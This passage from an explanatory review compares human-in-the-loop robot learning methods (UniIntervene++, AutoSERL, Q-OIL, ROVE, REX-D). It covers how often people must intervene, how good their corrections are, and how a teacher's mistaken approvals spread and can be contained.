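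That comparison appears in *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Their newer system chooses between three controllers: the policy that is still learning, a program that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and a program that carries out a plan for the task using basic movements. The system learns which controller works best in each situation, and regularly lets the policy act without help to measure how much it has improved.

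| System | Success rate | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.77% |

With UniIntervene++, people had almost nothing to do, but the robot's own policy controlled only 44% of the training steps. The two programs controlled nearly all the rest. When Lin and colleagues removed the task plan and human corrections on two tasks, the policy never succeeded. The engineer who writes the task program therefore now does much of the teacher's work.

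AutoSERL, the method in *One Demonstration Is Enough*, uses a single demonstration. If the arm strays more than 2 cm from the demonstrated path, a program usually guides it back. If the arm makes no progress near the target for 20 steps, the program returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. The guidance switches off once the robot completes the task with few corrections.

In Lin and colleagues' own tests, AutoSERL succeeded in 50 out of 50 trials on all six tasks, and took no longer to train than HIL-SERL on five of them. However, the objects normally started in the same place, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one demonstration can't prepare a robot for very varied failures. In one example, the gripper closed without picking up a ring, and AutoSERL guided the arm back to the demonstrated path without ever opening the gripper to try again.

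### Who still has to watch?

An hour of training with UniIntervene++ requires about 28 seconds of human steering on average. But Lin and colleagues keep a person as a safety override, and report that most takeovers happen early, when the untrained policy may enter unsafe states. Somebody therefore has to be ready to take over throughout at least that period. The published figures don't include the time people spent watching.

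Deng and colleagues likewise say that people remain important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures. These failures matter most for safety and are probably the hardest for a person to catch after an hour with nothing to do. UniIntervene's trigger is also unlikely to catch them, because it responds to a lack of progress. For example, a robot that quickly moves a peg lying on its side towards the hole appears to be making good progress until the peg rolls away.

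AutoSERL needed no live corrections in its own experiments, but a person still chose the recovery points before training and marked each attempt as a success or failure. These systems greatly reduce the teacher's work, but experiments with them haven't shown that a robot can train safely with nobody present.

### How good are human corrections?

Human takeovers are often less helpful than researchers assume. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people familiar with steering robots to supervise a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. The participants took over when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress. They controlled about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps recorded across the 24 runs.

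The researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate how quickly each action would lead to success. By this measure, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. On average, an action during a takeover left the robot 3.16 times as many steps from the goal as the best available action would have, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations.

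People also often did poorly when they controlled the robot for longer stretches. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over, and in 83.0% it progressed more slowly than the reference policy would have.

People stepped in mainly when progress had stalled. Just before a takeover, the robot's individual actions were about as good as usual, but its progress had levelled off or reversed over the preceding steps. A simple predictor based on recent progress identified 61% of interventions, compared with 45% for one based on the quality of the current action. However, only 17.5% of the first predictor's alarms and 11.4% of the second's were correct.

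This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on takeovers for safety. If people respond to a stalled robot, they may still not respond in time to one that is about to do something harmful. Teegavarapu and colleagues didn't measure accidents, so this is an inference, but it is a good reason to have the robot check dangerous actions itself.

The study may make people look worse than they are. The reference policy had learned one way of doing each task, so a person who grasped an object from the other side might get a low score for a good action. Participants also saw the scene through two camera views and could not rotate the gripper. But they all had experience steering robots, so beginners might well have done worse.

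### Knowing what to do but not being able to do it

A person who can easily put bread in a toaster may struggle to do it with a robot's hands. In *ROVE*, the teacher wears a virtual-reality headset and controls a whole humanoid robot by moving their own body. Before taking over, the teacher has to match the robot's pose as closely as possible. Even skilled teachers often hesitated at first, pulled the hand back, or spent time adjusting to the robot's position.

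Training on the teachers' takeovers with HG-DAgger made the robot worse at both erasing a whiteboard and putting bread in a toaster than training on ordinary demonstrations alone. The robot also often hesitated, as its teachers had.

*ROVE* therefore treats the start of a takeover separately from the recovery that follows. It learns to estimate how promising each situation is and uses these estimates to favour the teacher's more useful actions. Over three rounds of practice and correction, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 57% to 87% on the toaster task. For comparison, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses a simpler takeover method that discards the beginning of each takeover.

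A teacher's experience matters even when the teacher only has to mark a point for the robot to drive to. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), every participant watched the same pre-recorded robot run, so differences in their responses came from the people. Jiang and colleagues used data from the 27 participants to build simulated novices and experts, who answered each alert immediately by marking a point. Even though these answers were immediate, the robot with learned alerts took 41 seconds to recover with a novice's help and 29 seconds with an expert's.

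### What teachers think the robot is learning

Teachers decide what to show partly by guessing what the robot already knows, and they often guess wrong. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. It found that teachers expect a robot to improve during the lesson, as a human pupil would, but many robots update only after the lesson ends.

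Teachers also judge learning by how the robot behaves. In some studies, the robot followed a script or moved its gaze responsively but wasn't learning. Teachers still changed their timing and exaggerated their movements to help it. Their effort had no effect on what the robot later did, and they had no reliable way to tell.

Requests can help with this problem because the teacher can see from them what the robot lacks. In one study reviewed by Dallas and colleagues, people who gave all their demonstrations before the robot learned produced more redundant examples and had a higher mental workload than people whose robot learned as it went and asked for demonstrations. Dallas and colleagues conclude that the timing of human input matters more than the amount. Their review covers a small selection of studies and wasn't meant to be systematic, but the conclusion is consistent with other studies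 in which requested demonstrations gave better results.

A request helps only if the teacher understands it. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the learned alerts improved performance without increasing trust. People slightly preferred to trust the fixed rule, though the difference was well within chance. The researchers suggest that the fixed rule matched signs of trouble that people could see, such as a robot standing still. A robot that asks about a danger no one can see may need to explain the danger, for example by saying "This peg may roll away if I place it now", which is easier to answer sensibly than a flashing light.

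### How one wrong answer spreads

The harm from a teacher's mistake depends on what the robot does with the answer. The danger check in REX-D is especially vulnerable because an approval can only raise the accepted risk. Suppose the robot correctly predicts a 30% chance of losing a lying peg and asks for confirmation, and a distracted teacher approves. The accepted risk rises to 31%, so the robot now places lying pegs without asking. It loses about 30 in every 100, and the teacher gets no chance to correct the mistake.

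Even a careful teacher will probably approve a dangerous action eventually. If the robot asks about 50 dangerous actions and the teacher has a 2% chance of wrongly approving each one, the chance of at least one mistaken approval is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%.

A poor demonstration usually does less lasting harm to a robot that learns a model. Suppose the teacher places a lying peg directly and gets lucky. The robot records a real success, so it first estimates that the action always works. If it then tries the action ten times and succeeds seven times, its estimate falls to 8 out of 11, or 73%. The later data nearly correct the mistake, but the robot loses three pegs while collecting them.

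Robots that copy their teachers have more trouble with a bad demonstration, because it stays in the training data and nothing there marks it as bad. Weighting can also increase its influence. HIL-SERL draws equally on demonstrations and practice, so one bad demonstration among 20 of equal length initially supplies 2.5% of all the data used for training. In the memory-card task, it would have been only about 0.3% of the recorded steps. HIL-SERL can still learn from its reward that the teacher's action was poor, but a method that only copies cannot.

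In a fleet, one person's mistake can also reach every robot that shares the policy.

### Limiting the damage

One remedy is to use human actions as suggestions. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the robot a small bonus b for actions like those the teacher took. The obvious way to do this would be dangerous, because the bonus would also raise the value of the mistakes that led to the takeover, and the robot might learn to get itself rescued. Q-OIL therefore keeps two estimates of value. One, Q_task, learns only from the task reward. The other, which trains the policy, moves towards

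$$r + b + \alpha\,Q_{\text{task}}(s', a')$$

The future part comes from Q_task, so the bonus doesn't spread back to earlier steps. It also has less influence as takeovers become rarer.

In two tasks on real two-armed robots, Q-OIL did better than a method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning. It put a bottle into the side pocket of a bag in 50% of trials, compared with 0% for the other method, and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70%, compared with 30%. It also needed less human control in both tasks. But Q_task still learns from attempts that a person rescued, so Q-OIL alone doesn't solve the problem of mistakes that look harmless because somebody always fixes them.

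*ROVE*'s weighting has a different weakness. It deliberately gives more weight to good outcomes than bad ones, so that a clumsy teacher doesn't make a promising situation look hopeless. The same optimism can hide real danger. Suppose an action succeeds 70% of the time, with a value of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If good surprises count nine times as much as bad ones, the estimated value v satisfies

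$$0.9 \times 0.7 \times (1 - v) = 0.1 \times 0.3 \times v$$

which gives v = 0.95. The method can't tell whether a failure came from a clumsy teacher or from an action that is inherently risky, so a lying peg would look almost safe to place.

A robot that learns from reward as well as from the teacher can correct many of the teacher's mistakes, but only if the reward penalizes the harm they cause. The robot usually has to act on bad advice before it can learn from the reward that the advice was bad. That is acceptable if the result is an inefficient grasp, but not if the action snaps the peg.

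Asking twice is an easy safeguard against mistaken approvals. If the teacher's mistakes are independent, requiring two approvals reduces the error rate from 2% to 0.04%, and the chance of a mistaken approval in 50 dangerous requests falls from 64% to 2%. But if half of the mistakes happen because the camera view is misleading, the teacher will probably repeat those, and the chance falls only to about 40%. A second teacher with the same view may not help much, so the robot should show the scene from another angle or ask the question differently.

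Several teachers can vote on whether an action is safe, but the robot can't always average their demonstrations. If one teacher goes left around an obstacle and another goes right, the average path runs straight into it.

REX-D's approvals could also expire. If the robot had to ask again after every ten uses of an action, it would lose three pegs on average from a mistaken approval of a 30% risk before the teacher could refuse it. The teacher would have to answer more questions, but the rule could apply only to actions that might do permanent damage.
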